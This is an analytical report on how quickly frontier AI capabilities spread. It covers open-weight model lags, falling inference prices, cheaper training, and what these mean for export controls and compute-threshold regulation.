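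General science benchmarks don't show how close two models are in dangerous capabilities. GLM-5.2 came within two points of Mythos Preview on graduate-level questions that include biology, but the questions are multiple-choice and also cover chemistry and physics. Knowing the right answer is very different from guiding a novice through laboratory work. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results.

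One likely reason for the difference is that hacking is much easier to test. A computer can check whether an exploit works, and researchers can run the same simulated attack hundreds of times. They need volunteers, equipment and safe substitutes for the dangerous work to find out whether a model would help an untrained person in a laboratory. A government that wants to withhold a closed model because of biological risks can therefore estimate roughly how long open-weight models take to catch up in general and in hacking, but it has no comparably reliable estimate for biological capabilities.

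## The falling price of running a model

A published model is free to download, but users need chips and electricity to run it, or must pay a host that supplies them. A government can use the capability lag to judge when outsiders will be able to get the equivalent of a closed model, but it also needs the inference price to judge how much they can afford to use that model. Estimates of how fast the inference price is falling range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, largely because researchers measure different prices.

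### Three prices

According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), suppliers' median list price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under 50 cents in early 2026. This median doesn't account for how good the models are or how many tokens they need for a job.

The price of a task at fixed capability is the least a customer can pay for any model to do a given job to a given standard. The price of using the current frontier is what the customer pays for the best model on sale to do the same job.

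Suppose the best model in January costs $10 per million tokens and uses 20,000 tokens on a programming task, so the task costs 20 cents. A year later, a small model does the task equally well at $1 per million tokens. It reasons longer, using 40,000 tokens, so the task costs 4 cents. The new best model costs $8 per million tokens but uses 200,000 tokens because it checks its work repeatedly, so the task costs $1.60.

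| Price | January | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, per million tokens | $10 | $8 | Down 20% |
| The task, to January's standard | $0.20 | $0.04 | Down 80% |
| The task, with the best model | $0.20 | $1.60 | Up eightfold |

A government that wants to keep a fixed skill from criminals should watch the price of doing the task to January's standard. The price of using the best model matters more if the goal is to hold back a rival at the frontier.

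### Estimates from 2025

In March 2025, Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of matching leading models' scores on six benchmarks had fallen. Depending on the score, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and got 33% of the questions right. By December 2024, Microsoft's small open-weight model Phi 4 cost 12 cents per million tokens and got 53% right.

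Epoch AI warned that the fastest price drops had all come in the most recent year and might not last. The price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same questions fell from $7.50 to 12 cents in seven months. The top of the range, a nearly 900-fold drop per year, comes from a trend line through only four models, extended to a full year.

A much lower estimate, 5-fold to 10-fold a year, came in November 2025 from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. From archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website they recovered the lowest token prices for each model since April 2024, and they multiplied these by the number of tokens the model had used in Epoch AI's tests. For the science questions this gave 138 prices for 93 models. They then dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and fitted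 this equation to the rest:

log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × performance + c × time + error

Performance is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and c measures how fast the price changes at constant performance. Each year, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 on the science questions, 11.7 on competition mathematics and 4.7 on fixing software bugs. The software estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are compatible with no fall.

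Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch AI's:

- Newer models, especially reasoning models, use more tokens per answer, which a price per token leaves out.
- Their data start in April 2024 and miss the steep falls of the first year or so after GPT-4.
- They had almost ten times as many models for each benchmark.

They also tried to separate the causes of the price decline. Any company can host an open-weight model, so they expected its price to stay close to the cost of the chips and to fall mainly because of better technology. If prices for all models fall faster than open-weight prices, competition probably explains some of the difference. They then divided the rate of decline in open-weight prices by the rate of hardware improvement, using an estimate that the cost of a given amount of chip performance drops 30% a year. They attributed the rest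 to better algorithms.

| Yearly fall in price | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Part due to competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Part due to cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Part due to better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The three parts multiply to give the total, apart from rounding, but the split is rough. The confidence intervals for all models and for open-weight models overlap heavily, so competition may have contributed nothing. Closed developers may also have improved their algorithms faster than open-weight developers, in which case part of the effect attributed to competition came from better algorithms.

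Prices fell fastest for models in the highest band of scores on the science questions, by about 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest band. A capability therefore seems to get cheaper quickly at first and more slowly later. Meanwhile, the cost of testing each new model stayed flat or rose, because the newest models were larger and reasoned for longer. Running the software benchmark on some of them cost thousands of dollars.

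### Prices in 2026

American businesses paid much less per token as 2026 went on. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, tracks what its customers pay after discounts. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that the average price fell 41% between March and early September, from $1.15 to 68 cents per million tokens. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that by November it had dropped another 21% in a month. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), which used a different measure, reported a 39% fall from October to November.

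These averages reflect both developers' price cuts and customers' moves to cheaper models, as Ramp's chief economist explained to Roytburg (2026) in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. If every customer switched from a developer's best model to its mid-range one, the average would fall even if no price had changed.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) adjusts model prices for capability, using data from January 2025 to July 2026. An index that follows each model's own price, a common method for ordinary goods, fell only about 7% a year. After adjustment for capability, prices fell roughly 1.6-fold a year, or nearly 40%. The average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year, so the whole decline came from new models that did more for similar money. In Ramp's April 2026 figures, for example, businesses paid $2.31 per million tokens for GPT-4o, which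 was nearly two years old, and $1.42 for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's new flagship.

The index's 1.6-fold fall is far smaller than the 5-fold to 10-fold fall that Gundlach and colleagues found. The two cover different periods, and the index measures the price of tokens, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of running whole benchmarks. The choice of models probably matters too. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that were poor value, their estimate for the science questions fell from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold, and their estimate for open-weight models fell to 1.2-fold. The best-value models are the better guide for export controls, because someone trying to get around a control needs only one cheap supplier.

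Prices for frontier models went up. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, twice the price of Opus 5, and the price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations, according to the investor Tunguz. Digital Today reported that OpenAI doubled its token prices with GPT-5.5.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released eleven weeks later. At launch, Luna cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, against $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5. Luna beat GPT-5.5 on 9 of 23 benchmarks and lost on 14, and it was much worse at recalling details from long documents (41% against 82%). OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80%, to about 20 cents and $1.20. Customers could now get much of a recent flagship's ability for a twenty-fifth of its list price, while access to the newest flagships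 was becoming more expensive.

Scarce computing capacity pushed costs up at the same time. Tunguz reported that in the spring, the rent for one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose 48% in two months to $4.08 an hour, and the cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices by 20%. By November, the short-term rent for a B200, a Blackwell chip, was 28% higher than in May, according to TMTPost's Chinese news report *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. The price of two-year contracts rose by only 14%, which may mean that renters expected the shortage to ease.

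Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The demand figure is rough and based partly on traffic that Google reports. Epoch AI expected the shortage to make frontier access more expensive and push everyday users towards smaller models, which is roughly what happened.

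Token prices and chip rents therefore moved in opposite directions in 2026. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppliers can also get more tokens from each hour of chip time. In the year to November, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But no one renting a Blackwell chip in 2026 benefited from the 30% yearly fall in hardware costs that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

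### How rival hosts affect the price

A host of an open-weight model has no training costs to recover, so the lowest price it can charge without losing money depends mostly on chip rent. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips running the open-weight Kimi K2.6 can produce about 400,000 output tokens a second when users send 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 they get back. At $4.08 per chip per hour, the rack costs $294 an hour and produces 1.44 billion tokens, or about 20 cents per million output tokens. Idle time and longer requests would raise that cost. With 128,000 tokens of input, typical of some agent work, output drops about 40-fold and the cost rises to around $8 per million.

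Hosts aren't quite interchangeable, so competition may not push prices all the way down to this level. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that companies serving the same open-weight model differ in quality, speed and availability as well as price, and that these differences change over time. A customer who needs reliable results may have to pay more than the lowest advertised price.

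Some hosts also have lower costs than others. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes an auction in which model providers bid to serve each request. The cheapest provider that meets the customer's quality threshold wins and is paid the second-cheapest provider's cost. The winner's margin ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the threshold. So even with open bidding, the price can stay well above the lowest cost if only one provider is both cheap and good enough.

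Open-weight models can also hold down the price of closed ones. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a closed developer has to limit its prices once customers have a credible alternative, even if few of them switch. Its main example is DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price. This would reconcile Phillips's 2026 finding that cheap open models were one cause of falling prices with Ramp's finding, from the same year, that only 3.6% of the businesses in its data used a service that offers them. But the price war between OpenAI and Anthropic could also explain the fall, and nobody has separated the two effects.

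Hosting open models is already a large business. By the time of Cloutier and colleagues' study, the host Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

### Running a model on a gaming card

People with suitable hardware can run models themselves, without a hosting company that could see what they are doing. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top-end gaming card that cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. One of these models, a version of Qwen3 released in July 2025, scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December. Epoch AI added that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

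Memory limits the size of the model a graphics card can run. The RTX 5090 holds 32 gigabytes, and a common compressed format uses half a byte for each weight. That Qwen3 model has about 30 billion weights, which take up 15 gigabytes. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion, which take up 500 gigabytes and would fill sixteen cards. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, but this reduces computation, not the memory they need, as the blog Intelligibberish (2026) points out.

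Epoch AI had not published an update to its 2025 estimate by the end of October 2026, and other evidence is mixed. In May, Intelligibberish listed a 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 model, small enough to run on one gaming graphics card, with a score of 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had scored 74.9% nine months earlier. This fits the estimate, but SWE-bench Verified is public, and open-weight models tend to do better on public tests than on private ones.

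*The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecasts that one RTX 5090 will run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was already about six months behind the frontier in CAISI's tests, so the forecast implies a longer lag of about two years. Phones seem to lag by a similar amount. Tunguz reports that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matched GPT-4o 23 months after GPT-4o's release, though on an early and fairly easy programming test. The one-year lag probably still holds for short tasks that resemble public benchmarks, but nobody has measured the lag for long agent tasks.

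### A task that costs $1,000

Suppose a model can do a task today for $1,000. The table shows what the task would cost in one and two years at the two ends of Gundlach and colleagues' range, and at the 1.6-fold rate from *The Price of Intelligence*.

| Yearly fall | One run, after 1 year | One run, after 2 years | 10,000 runs, after 1 year | 10,000 runs, after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | $625 | $391 | $6.25 million | $3.9 million |
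| 5-fold | $200 | $40 | $2 million | $400,000 |
| 10-fold | $100 | $10 | $1 million | $100,000 |

Today 10,000 runs would cost $10 million. Falling prices matter little to someone who needs a single run, since the price was never much of an obstacle, but they matter much more to someone who wants to attack thousands of targets. At the 10-fold rate, a job that only a state or a large company can pay for now would be within reach of a small criminal group in two years, though at the 1.6-fold rate it would not.

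The number of chips needed to run a model falls more slowly than the price. Competition lowers the price without reducing the computation, and cheaper hardware helps only those who can buy the new chips. A country limited to its existing chips benefits only from better algorithms, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate reduce the computation needed about threefold a year. If the 10,000 runs would occupy 900 chips for a month today, they would still occupy 100 in two years, whereas the 10-fold annual fall in price would suggest 9.

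### Low prices and control

The low price of a closed model doesn't show that withholding it is futile. Luna is closed, so OpenAI can refuse to serve a customer however little it charges. OpenAI's finance chief said in September that Luna cost less than some Chinese open-weight models. If the United States barred a foreign company from using Luna, the company could switch to one of those models, but it would pay more and might get lower quality. Whether withholding a model is futile depends on the price of the best substitute that the government cannot withhold, and cheap substitutes mostly provide older capability.

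A country under chip controls may also be unable to get enough chips to run a model for millions of workers, whatever it is willing to pay. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees were each using about a million output tokens a day. Giving 10 million workers that much from a model like Kimi K2.6 would take about 67,000 Blackwell chips running at full capacity around the clock. At $4.08 per chip per hour, this comes to about 65 cents per worker per day. Most employers could easily afford that, but the price assumes that somebody will rent out the chips.

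Prices can also go back up. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that suppliers with spare capacity have been selling tokens below the cost of production to win customers, and compares this to the early years of deregulated electricity markets. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) describes developers with negative margins and discounted compute, and reports a projection that OpenAI would burn through $14 billion in 2026. That projection does not by itself show that tokens are subsidized, because a developer can make money on every token and still lose billions on training. The same article reports that Anthropic's margin rose from −94% in 2024 to about 40% in 2025.

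Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, raised the price of tokens on its own platform by 83% in early 2026, Fast Company Middle East reported, after its margin had grown from 3% in 2024 to 19% in 2025. Analysts at JP Morgan attributed the increases to growing demand. Because Z.ai publishes its models' weights, customers can take the same model to another host or run it themselves, but somebody still has to pay for the chips. If subsidies ended or rents kept rising, anyone planning 10,000 runs might have to wait another year or two for the price to come back down.

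## The falling cost of training to a fixed level

Low inference prices help only people who can get a model someone else has trained. If every developer stopped publishing weights, people shut out of the closed models would have to train their own. The cost of training a model to a given level of capability has been falling for years, so more developers can do it. This can also make chip controls less effective, since a country that needs less compute to train a model needs fewer chips.

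### The access effect and the performance effect

Training gets cheaper with better chips and better algorithms. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put both causes into one model. A developer who invests i dollars gets a compute budget of b operations, which yields a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

f_h is the price performance of hardware, and f_a is algorithmic efficiency. Both improve over time, so the same investment buys a better model each year. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Between 2012 and 2022, better image-recognition algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given accuracy every nine months. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training the language model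 GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price.

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects. The access effect is that reaching a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that each actor, including the richest developers, gets more performance from a fixed budget.

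In their example, a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual all start out unable to train a model with a certain "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large developer can train one first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual has Capability X, the other two have models that can do much more.

The access effect makes it harder for a government to keep Capability X from criminals, because the number of people who could train a model with it only grows. But a government trying to stay ahead of a rival may not lose any of its lead, because its own developers have also advanced in the meantime.

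The leaders' advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more compute can no longer do noticeably better. In direct competition, however, a tiny advantage can matter a great deal. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where the slightly faster program earns the profit. Some military uses, such as software designed to defeat an opponent's software, probably resemble trading more than digit recognition.

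### How long a smaller developer needs

The access effect can be turned into a waiting time. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g each year, so a year from now a developer will need only 1/g of today's operations to reach today's level. The leader trains its best model today with C operations, and a smaller developer can afford a fraction f of that. After t years, the smaller developer's f × C operations do as much as f × C × g^t operations do today. It reaches the leader's present level when

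f × C × g^t = C

C cancels out, and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(1/f) / ln(g)

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 15 months if g is 6 and 25 months if g is 3.

| Share of the leader's compute | Wait at g = 3 | Wait at g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8 months | 5 months |
| 1/10 | 25 months | 15 months |
| 1/100 | 50 months | 31 months |
| 1/1,000 | 75 months | 46 months |

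The wait grows slowly as a rival's compute shrinks. At g = 6, cutting that compute from a half to a tenth of the leader's adds 10 months, and cutting it to a hundredth adds another 15.

The leader improves during the wait too. If both budgets stay the same, the smaller developer always trails by the same t, so the formula also gives the steady lag between them. Run backwards, it gives the share of the leader's compute that a known lag implies:

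f = g^(−t)

| Observed lag | Implied share at g = 3 | Implied share at g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 76% | 64% |
| 4 months | 69% | 55% |
| 8 months | 48% | 30% |
| 10 months | 40% | 22% |

Most estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones fall within the range in this table. If better algorithms were the only way to catch up, the best open-weight developers would have to be training with between a fifth and three quarters of the leader's compute.

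That conclusion depends on several assumptions. Pilz and colleagues state three for their model: each actor's investment stays constant, all actors get efficiency improvements equally, and each can use only the models it trains itself. The formula also assumes that capability depends only on compute and algorithms, which leaves out differences in data and engineering skill.

Constant investment is the least realistic of these assumptions. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for the largest models doubled every six months from 2010, or quadrupled every year. If both developers quadruple their training compute each year while g is 6, the smaller one's compute, measured by what it can achieve, grows 24-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute then reaches the leader's level after 9 months instead of 15. A four-month lag implies that the smaller developer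 has 35% of the leader's compute, and an eight-month lag implies 12%.

If only the leader's budget grows, the smaller developer falls further behind. After a year of fourfold growth in the leader's budget, the smaller developer's budget goes from a tenth of the leader's to a fortieth, and its lag at g = 6 grows from 15 months to 25.

The formula is useful mainly as a check. Suppose an intelligence agency believes that a rival trains its models with a tenth of the leader's compute, and that neither budget is growing. At g = 6, the rival should be 15 months behind. If it is only five months behind, better algorithms shared by everyone cannot explain the smaller gap. The rival may have more chips than the agency thinks, or better algorithms than the leader's. It may also have trained its models for the tests, or be learning from the leader's models through distillation. Tighter chip controls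 would address only the first of these explanations.

### How fast efficiency grows

The waiting times depend heavily on g, which nobody can measure directly. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so outsiders have to estimate it, and then estimate how much an older algorithm would have needed to do as well.

The most useful recent estimate of g is about six, from Epoch AI's *Rosetta Stone* paper of December 2025. After DeepSeek released R1, Epoch AI cited an older estimate of about three. That estimate covers only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and Epoch AI noted that including later stages would raise it. The *Rosetta Stone* estimate is based on benchmark scores, which reflect every stage. However, scores can exaggerate progress if developers train for the tests, so the true figure could be lower than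 six.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of much faster progress inside the leading companies, at tenfold a year, and guesses how a company would calculate such a figure. In an invented example, a company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Researchers work out that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the efficiency gain is a little over threefold.

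That calculation includes the extra benefit the new algorithms bring on a larger run. If the company used them at the 2025 scale of 10^25 operations, the old algorithms might need only 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. Scale matters because some improvements have little effect, or even make results worse, in small training runs and help only in large ones.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes an attempt to separate improvements that work at any size from those that work only at large scale. Researchers at the University of Chicago reviewed the history of language models and tested several improvements on a small version of GPT-2, with 165 million weights, to find how much more compute they would have needed to reach the same result without each one. Three improvements that work at any size together cut the compute needed by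 a factor of 3.5. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50, but only at large scale. Josephson estimates that improvements that depend on scale account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far.

That estimate is shaky because the team tested only one small model, relied on older papers to judge what happens at large scale, and left out the later stages of training. But if Josephson is even roughly right, a developer with little compute gets a much lower g than the leading developers. At f = 1/10, a g of 3 instead of 6 lengthens the wait by ten months. This delay helps a control more against hobbyists and small criminal groups than against a state, because a state-backed laboratory can usually train at a scale where the big improvements work.

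Researchers find efficiency improvements by running experiments, which also take compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In this model, a developer with as many staff as the leader but a tenth of its research compute would progress about 35% as fast. If the leader's g were 6, the smaller developer's would be 1.9, and with a tenth of the leader's training compute it would need more than three and a half years to reach the leader's present level.

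No real developer is that isolated, because researchers change jobs, publish papers and work out one another's methods. But the leading companies publish less than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect this secrecy to widen the leaders' advantage, because new methods then spread only through leaks or when somebody else discovers them.

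Growth in efficiency may have sped up in 2026. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast as the 0.022 a year between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI did not publish the compute used for each model, so larger training runs may explain part of the drop.

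### What DeepSeek-V3's training figure leaves out

The best-known evidence for cheap training is DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024. Josephson reports that its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The final run of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was about as capable, took 30.84 million chip-hours on the more powerful H100, eleven times as many. If an H800 rents for $2 an hour, DeepSeek's run cost about $5.6 million. About 2,000 chips could finish the run in 58 days.

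Epoch AI saw this as an example of the usual trend rather than a break with it. But the trend explains only part of the difference. The two models came out five months apart, and at g = 6, five months of progress would cut the compute needed by about half. Meta probably used an inefficient design, and DeepSeek was probably also well ahead of the trend.

The comparison with Llama is reasonably fair, because both figures cover only the final run. Treating $5.6 million as the price of creating DeepSeek-V3 is a different matter. It leaves out the following costs:

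- Before a final run, researchers try out designs, mixtures of data and settings in many smaller runs, and some of them fail.
- Somebody has to pay the researchers and engineers, and collect and clean the data.
- A rental price spreads the cost of a chip over years of use. A company that cannot rent has to buy the whole cluster, even if it needs the chips for only two months.
- DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, so R1 cost more than V3 did.

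The experiments could easily use more computing power than the final run. Josephson argues that DeepSeek's most important improvements work best at scale, which suggests that the company needed fairly large runs to test them. If, for illustration, its experiments used nine times as many chip-hours as the final run, the whole project used about 28 million, close to the figure for Llama's final run.

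How much the omissions matter depends on who is training. The first developer to reach a level must pay for the experiments. A follower that knows which design worked can skip many of them, so its total cost may be much closer to that of the final run. DeepSeek's small figure therefore understates what it cost the company to invent its methods, but it may be a fair estimate of what it would cost a competent imitator to copy them. Chip export controls that make experiments harder could slow a country's own discoveries without doing much to stop it from copying those made elsewhere.

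At the leading American companies, too, a single training run can be a small share of spending on computing. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would need 27.8 million hours to carry out 10^26 operations. At $4.08 an hour, the rent for a Blackwell chip in spring 2026, that would cost $113 million. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. The $113 million training run would be about 1% of that bill, and the rest would cover other uses of chips, including experiments and answering customers.

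In the lag formula, f should therefore compare the sizes of final training runs. A company's total stock of chips is a poor guide to the size of its final run. A rival with a tenth of Anthropic's chips could do a final run as large as Anthropic's if it served fewer customers. Its lag would then come only from inferior algorithms.

### Anthropic's models and the 10^26 threshold

Several laws and rules use training compute to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate. The AI Diffusion Rule set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models above 10^25. Such a threshold works only if the compute needed to reach a worrying level of capability stays roughly the same.

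On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms and said that outsiders had usually overestimated Anthropic's training compute. The totals include the later stages of training, according to a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

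If the Diffusion Rule had still been in force, it would therefore have let Anthropic send the weights of most of its 2026 models anywhere without a licence. BIS meant the rule to control the most advanced closed models, but less than two years after it was written, it would not have covered some of them.

The arithmetic behind this is the same as for the lag. Suppose BIS had chosen 10^26 operations in January 2025 because a model of that size could do something dangerous. To keep catching models with that ability, it would have had to lower the threshold every year:

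| Date | Operations needed at g = 3 | Operations needed at g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| January 2026 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| January 2027 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion. It supported a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when California passed SB 53, its law on frontier AI, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. A tenfold cut offsets 25 months of progress at g = 3 and 15 months at g = 6, so the new threshold would soon need lowering too.

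Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models, so, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN, the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 and that methods developed since then have made training about three times as efficient. If so, matching Fable 5 would now take about 10^26 operations, or 13,000 chips running at 10^15 operations a second for 90 days. That is too much for a criminal group but not for a mid-sized country or a large company.

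Thresholds also go out of date as cheaper chips and growing budgets push ordinary models past a limit that once applied only to the most advanced ones. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from similar projections that regulators would have to cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time.

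Raising a compute threshold misses more of the efficient models that can do dangerous things, while lowering it catches more harmless ones. No single number solves both problems, because training compute is becoming a worse predictor of what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that regulators should then test, and updating the threshold regularly. Testing can clear the harmless models that the filter catches, but it doesn't help with a capable model that falls below the threshold, because nobody is required to test it.

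The efficiency gains also weaken proposals to monitor large clusters of chips instead of models. backslashN worries that some plans for an international agreement would let developers publish new algorithms freely, assuming that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to use them. As training requires fewer chips, smaller clusters become sufficient, and more of these escape notice.

### Do small budgets catch up?

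In the model of Pilz and colleagues, small developers keep improving, but the leaders can stay ahead indefinitely. Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that this lead won't last, because extra compute brings smaller and smaller improvements, until the leaders' enormous budgets give them little advantage.

A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *AI: Why "Meek," Low-Budget Models Could Soon Match High-Budget Performance* (2026), describes a calculation in which two developers each start with a training budget of $1,000. One, the leader, increases its budget 3.6-fold every year, while the other, the "meek" one, never does. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. The leader's loss drops faster at first, but then the gap narrows.

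The reason lies in how loss responds to compute. Research on scaling suggests a relationship of the form

loss = E + A / C^α

where C is compute adjusted for better algorithms, E is a floor below which no model can go, and A and α are constants. Each tenfold increase in C removes the same fraction of the loss that remains above the floor. The leader soon has little left to remove, and the meek developer, still some way above the floor, catches up.

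The table works through a simplified version with α = 0.15, a typical value. It assumes, as the brief does, that better algorithms double the effective compute per dollar every eight months and better chips double it every two years, which together quadruple it every year. The gap is given as a share of the initial loss above the floor, which was the same for both models.

| Year | Leader's budget | Meek developer's budget | Gap in loss |
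|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | $1,000 | 14% |
| 3 | $47,000 | $1,000 | 23% |
| 5 | $605,000 | $1,000 | 22% |
| 10 | $366 million | $1,000 | 11% |
| 15 | $221 billion | $1,000 | 4% |

By year 10, the leader spends 366,000 times as much for half the advantage it had in year 3.

Measured in time, however, the gap between the same two developers grows. The meek developer reaches the leader's year-3 level a little before year 6, almost three years later. It reaches the leader's year-10 level only in year 19, nine years later. The gap in loss shrinks because the leader's later improvements are small, but the meek developer takes longer and longer to match them. Whether a control on compute still achieves anything in year 10 therefore depends on how much those last small improvements are worth.

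One reply to the convergence argument is that cheaper training leads developers to spend more on it. Epoch AI made this case after the release of R1, when many commentators expected efficient training to reduce demand for chips. Better algorithms increase the return on a large run because the same money buys a better model, which can do more of the work that people would otherwise be paid for. By then, spending on AI compute had grown more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly. The trend has continued. By You's estimates, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, less than a twentieth of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026.

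Epoch AI accepts that this trend could end. Spending on computers rose to about 1% of US economic output by 2000, then declined once most people who wanted a computer had one. AI spending could follow the same course if AI stalls at the level of a good chatbot. Epoch AI thinks it more likely that AI will replace much human labour. Wages make up about 60% of US output and computer hardware about 0.6%, so spending has room to grow a hundredfold.

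The spending argument is an incomplete answer to *Meek Models*, though, because the calculation already includes 3.6-fold annual growth in the leader's budget. Even if that budget grew tenfold a year, the gap in the simplified version would peak at 35% instead of 24% and then shrink in the same way. Higher spending preserves the leaders' advantage only if small differences in loss matter in practice.

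There is good evidence that small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post in which OpenAI published its loss figures, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding progress in AI. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4, from 2023, about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, including solutions to open research problems. If these losses are natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 40%, and the mathematical model 47%.

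Small differences also accumulate over a long piece of work. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson consider how much text somebody would have to see to tell two models apart. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 20 tokens on average if the models' losses differ by 0.15, and about 300 if they differ by 0.01. Three hundred tokens is several paragraphs of chat, but an agent can easily use 200,000 on one task. Near-identical performance on short answers is therefore weak evidence of near-identical performance on long ones, though this does not prove that the better model will succeed more often.

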